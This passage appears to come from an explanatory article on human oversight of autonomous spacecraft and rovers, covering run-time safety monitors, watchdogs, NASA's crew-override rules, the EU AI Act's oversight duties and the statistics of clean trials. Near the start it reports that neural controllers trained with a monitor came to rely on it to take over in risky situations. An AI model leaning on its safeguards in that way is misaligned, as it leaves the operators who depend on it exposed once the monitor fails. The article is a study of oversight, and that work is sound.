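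Networks that trained with the monitor switched on came to depend on it to take over in risky situations, unless the researchers penalised them for each intervention. A network that depends on the monitor could complete many tests without a collision and still be dangerous if the monitor failed. Testers should count the monitor's interventions as well as the collisions, and run the network without the monitor in simulation.

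Most versions of the monitor took well under 2 milliseconds to run on the two types of processor tested. The inspection system needed a decision at most ten times a second, which left 100 milliseconds for each one. At that rate, an operator who took two seconds to react would miss 20 decisions.

Proving in advance that a network is safe would be better still. The STARS team and researchers at Stanford proved that one docking network would always reach its target, and never hit it too fast, from any starting point within a limited region. But the proof covered a simplified problem in two dimensions, and current methods can't handle problems that are much more complicated.

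The programme tested its software in simulations and on small drones that imitated satellites. It also built a prototype screen on which an operator can choose between trained networks and change, rank or switch off the safety limits. The operator can also override the network with prepared commands. Hobbs and colleagues left for later a study of how well operators use the screen, so the evidence from STARS is about the monitor and does not yet cover the person supervising it.

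### Hazards the monitor misses

The calculation for the rover assumed that the astronaut stood still. If she walks towards it at half a metre per second during the two seconds it takes to brake, the gap shrinks by a further metre and the rover stops 1.05 metres from her. If the rover's estimate of her position is also wrong by half a metre, the gap could be as small as 0.55 metres. The monitor would have worked as designed, but it can protect people only from hazards that its designers accounted for and its sensors can measure.

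Engineers can allow for a walking astronaut by making the rover brake a metre earlier. If they allowed for everything she might do, the rover would stop so often that the crew might switch the monitor off.

A monitor is also much less useful if it shares its sensors with the controller. In 2005, NASA's DART spacecraft collided with the satellite it was supposed to approach. Its collision-avoidance software relied on the same faulty estimates of position and speed as its navigation, according to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* (2006). In its technical requirements for crewed spacecraft, NASA (2023) warns that identical backups can all fail together in unexpected conditions. Backups that work differently can help, but only if they are separate enough.

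Wu and Vera note that fault-detection systems miss some anomalies. Such a system might have missed the helmet flood of 2013. NASA had overlooked the danger in its failure analysis, so a monitor based on that analysis would probably have had no limit for water in the helmet.

A *watchdog* deals with part of this problem by estimating whether a controller is about to perform badly and whether conditions differ from those in which engineers tested it. In their later paper on testing spacecraft autonomy, Hobbs and colleagues describe one for a small satellite whose neural network had to point a sensor within 30 degrees of a target and keep it at least 45 degrees from the Sun. About 1,250 seconds into a test in orbit, the sensor was no longer within 30 degrees of the target. The watchdog's prediction had begun to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes earlier.

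Six minutes would be enough for many human decisions, but this is a single event with no count of false alarms. The network was also behaving correctly, because it had turned away from the target to protect the sensor from the Sun. A supervisor would most need the watchdog to detect unfamiliar conditions, but the flight didn't test this because its conditions resembled those in the simulations.

### NASA's rules on taking control

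NASA certifies spacecraft to carry people under a procedure called NPR 8705.2, which NASA's list of directives still included in May 2026. In December 2023 it moved the technical requirements, without changing them, into a separate standard, NASA-STD-8719.29. Several of them divide control between the crew and the automation:

- The crew must be able to override high-level automation, including an automatic abort, when the change to manual control "will not cause a catastrophic event".
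- They must be able to steer the spacecraft by hand, except during the part of a launch in the atmosphere if the margins are too narrow for manual control to help. Choosing from options that the automated guidance offers doesn't count as steering.
- During launch, the spacecraft must start an abort automatically if it detects that the rocket is about to fail catastrophically. The crew and the ground must also be able to start one.
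- A single accidental action by an operator must not cause a catastrophe, even if one system has already failed.
- The functions that keep the crew alive must work without help from Earth. NASA's software handbook adds that they must also work without the crew, who may be absent or incapacitated.

The condition in the first requirement means that someone has to decide in advance when a change to manual control would be catastrophic. The standard gives this job to the spacecraft programme and NASA's independent technical authorities. In the cases they identify, the crew have no override.

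The standard also requires some evidence that a crew can use the controls. NASA says that manual control is not safe without tools such as displays, video and windows, and that programmes must verify these tools in a cockpit. When nothing has failed, the spacecraft must also receive one of the best three ratings from pilots on the ten-point Cooper-Harper scale, which measures how easily a vehicle can be controlled.

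In 1997, Mir's commander had full manual control of the Progress cargo ship but little to steer by except a television picture. That arrangement would probably have failed such a check. Today's standard also requires that the crew be able to tell an approaching uncrewed ship to stop, continue or back away.

A companion standard, NASA-STD-3001, covers human factors, including human error and repeated testing during design. NASA (2026) approved its latest revision on 14 July. NASA's *10.0 Crew Interfaces* describes the standard's requirement on display delay, which applies to manual flight and time-critical monitoring of automation. Delayed information can make an override useless even if the control works.

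### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as safety components in electricity and water supply. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person responsible must be able to:

- understand the system's limits and watch for unexpected behaviour;
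- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system in a safe state.

These duties do not apply yet. As the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

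Article 14 is unusual among laws in mentioning automation bias, but awareness of the bias may not achieve much. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues tested training that did not help people notice problems the machine had missed. Article 14 also doesn't set a minimum number of failures that a person must catch, so a maker could explain automation bias in the manual and fit a stop button without testing whether anyone notices a failure in time to press it.

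The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is more specific about self-driving vehicles. A supervisor must be able to stop and start such a machine remotely, or send it to a safe position. The supervisor must also have a complete and accurate view of its movement and be warned of any danger that requires intervention. When this supervisory function is off, the machine must not operate.

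The regulation would not have applied to the Australian mine where a bulldozer kept hitting an excavator for 14 seconds. The trainee there had a stop command and small camera views of that bulldozer, but no warning of the kind the regulation requires. A legal duty to warn would have helped only if the mine had also installed something that could detect the excavator. The regulation sensibly treats emergency stop buttons as a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them.

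### Who should have the last word?

According to a NASA briefing on the history of human-rating requirements, manual control is among the few that always cause the most argument. Supporters and opponents of the requirement can both cite accidents as evidence.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace it, which was the correct response. The operators misread their instruments, mistakenly believed that the system had too much water, and overrode the automatic protection by reducing the flow. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* says that about half of the core melted.

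In 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus landed on a wet runway in Warsaw. Its software blocked reverse thrust until both main sets of wheels were carrying weight. The aircraft touched down on one side first, and the other side settled about nine seconds later. The pilots knew they had landed, but they could not use reverse thrust in the meantime. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died.

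Simply giving those pilots an override would have created another danger. Two years earlier, a thrust reverser had deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767, causing a crash that killed all 223 people aboard. The Airbus software protected against a real hazard but detected landings poorly.

At Three Mile Island and in Warsaw, the side that had the last word also had the worse information. Designers rarely know beforehand which side that will be, but they can estimate how well people tell a wrong intervention from a right one. Suppose that in 100,000 movements the rover's monitor stops it correctly 1,000 times and wrongly 100 times. A crewmate with an override cancels 90 of the wrong stops, but also 50 of the correct ones. The override is worth having only if

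90 × harm from a wrong stop > 50 × harm from cancelling a correct one.

The crewmate should therefore have the override only if a wrong stop is at least 56 per cent as harmful as cancelling a correct one. On an ordinary day, a wrong stop delays the rover by a few minutes, while cancelling a correct stop could kill the astronaut, so the crewmate should not have the override. If the rover is carrying an injured astronaut who is running out of oxygen, a wrong stop could also kill, so the crewmate should have the override, even though her skill is the same.

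A limited override can reduce the conflict. For example, the crewmate could cancel the 2-metre limit only if the rover slows to 10 centimetres per second, a speed at which it can stop within 1 centimetre. The other limits would stay on, and the 2-metre limit would return automatically after a minute. This seems safer than letting operators switch off a constraint indefinitely, as the STARS screen appears to allow.

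Run-time assurance can also restrict the person. In a test at the Georgia Institute of Technology, people steered a simulated spacecraft with a joystick while software kept the spacecraft's sensor from pointing into a forbidden zone. The person can do anything except the few things the designers ruled out. This works well if the designers chose those restrictions correctly, but it could lead to another accident like the one in Warsaw if they did not.

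### Testing the person and the machine together

Only a test can show whether someone with the right to intervene does so in time. In its guidebook on testing autonomous systems, the Department of Defense (2025) explains that a central difficulty is that no operator is in continuous control. The machine has to respond to a wide range of conditions by itself, so testers can't rely on an operator to correct it in each one.

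Methods for testing people and AI together are still developing. HFES's *Proposed Standard* (2025) set out to create a common method and measures, particularly for high-risk uses. NASA has more experience with crewed spacecraft. Holden, Smith and colleagues (2022) recommend repeated evaluations during design, in which people similar to the eventual users work with realistic hardware, software and procedures.

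The satellite with the watchdog is a good example of how to test a machine in stages. Engineers began with thousands of simple simulations. They then ran ten tests with the software on a spacecraft processor and eight that also included control hardware, and finally flew the software. In every test, the network's decisions changed what happened next. Older spacecraft tests often used recorded data, so engineers could check that the software ran correctly but not what would result from its decisions.

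The processor tests showed that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between movements, and that the software had an error in how it calculated those commands. After the flight, the engineers compared the satellite's behaviour with the ground tests, using the real starting conditions, and found that the two closely matched. The match shows that the simulations were realistic, but not that anyone could have predicted the flight exactly.

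The programme did not inject faults such as a broken sensor. Hobbs and colleagues also left a full account of the safety monitor's performance for later. They recommend tests with human operators but report none for this satellite. The programme's results are good evidence of how the network performs in normal conditions, but they provide almost no evidence about oversight.

A test of oversight for the rover would need a realistic control room, long stretches in which nothing goes wrong, and failures that the crewmate doesn't expect. Testers could measure several things:

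| Measure | How to obtain it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Failures detected | Count how many she notices before the monitor acts | Whether she is still watching |
| Detection time | Time from the first visible sign until she reacts | Whether the display makes faults obvious |
| Awareness | Ask where the astronaut is and what the rover will do next | Whether she could take over |
| Recovery time | Time from her reaction until the rover reaches a safe state | Whether the controls work quickly enough |
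| Unnecessary stops | Count how often she stops a healthy rover | Whether she is simply stopping everything |

Endsley developed the best-known method for measuring awareness, which is to freeze the simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask questions. Blank screens prevent people from looking up the answers, but the freeze interrupts their work and may make them more alert afterwards. Asking questions while the simulation runs is less disruptive but adds to their workload.

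Testers can then include the detection and recovery times in the time budget for taking over. They should use the slowest times as well as the average, because the slowest supervisor puts the astronaut in the most danger.

After the first failure, a participant will expect another, so only her first response is good evidence of how someone would react after seeing the rover work for months. If 28 of 30 people catch their first failure, the observed rate is 93 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78 to 99 per cent. Testers should also try failures that the monitor can't detect, because the crewmate is the last protection against them.

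### Readiness and trust

Engineers often describe a technology's maturity with *technology readiness levels*, which run from 1 (a basic principle has been observed) to 9 (the system has succeeded in real missions). *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2023) proposed a two-dimensional scale for readiness and trust. Separating the two is useful because operators may be unwilling to rely on a system even after it has flown successfully.

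A high level of trust is not evidence of safety, and a readiness level applies only to the task and conditions in which people established it. For this reason, NASA expanded ground control of the station's arm step by step. Hobbs and colleagues say that placing the STARS system on the scale will require more research.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Even a perfect series of tests proves less than it seems to. If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent. For small *p*, it is

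*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | about 1 in 10 |
| 300 | about 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

Eight hardware tests without a failure would be compatible with a system that fails almost a third of the time. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because the approximation is poor for so few trials.) To show that failures are rarer than 1 in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700 in total.

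Computers can run 3,000 simulations quickly. With human participants, 3,000 half-hour sessions at ten a day would take 300 working days, and the participants would stop being surprised long before the end.

Testing the rover and its human overseers separately takes far fewer sessions with people than testing them together. Suppose 3,000 trials without a dangerous mistake show that the rover makes one less than once in 1,000 movements. Testers then introduce one dangerous mistake for each of 30 crewmates, and all 30 catch it, which suggests that people miss fewer than one in ten. Multiplying the two rates gives fewer than 1 uncaught dangerous mistake in 10,000 movements. Showing this directly would take about 30,000 trials without an uncaught mistake, with a person watching each one.

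But multiplying the rates is valid only if people catch real mistakes as often as staged ones. Dust that confuses the rover's laser may also hide the astronaut from the crewmate's camera, so the rover and the crewmate could both miss the astronaut. Confidence in the combined figure is also lower, because two 95 per cent limits can only be relied on to both hold about 90 per cent of the time.

The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Running the same simulation of a trained network 3,000 times is usually no better than running it once. A software update may change the software's behaviour, in which case the old trials no longer count in full. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have not yet worked out how to verify a spacecraft that keeps learning in flight.

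For these reasons, NASA does not accept a calculated probability as proof that a spacecraft is safe. Programmes must also identify the biggest risks, explain how they control them, and show that the crew's means of survival would work in the time available.
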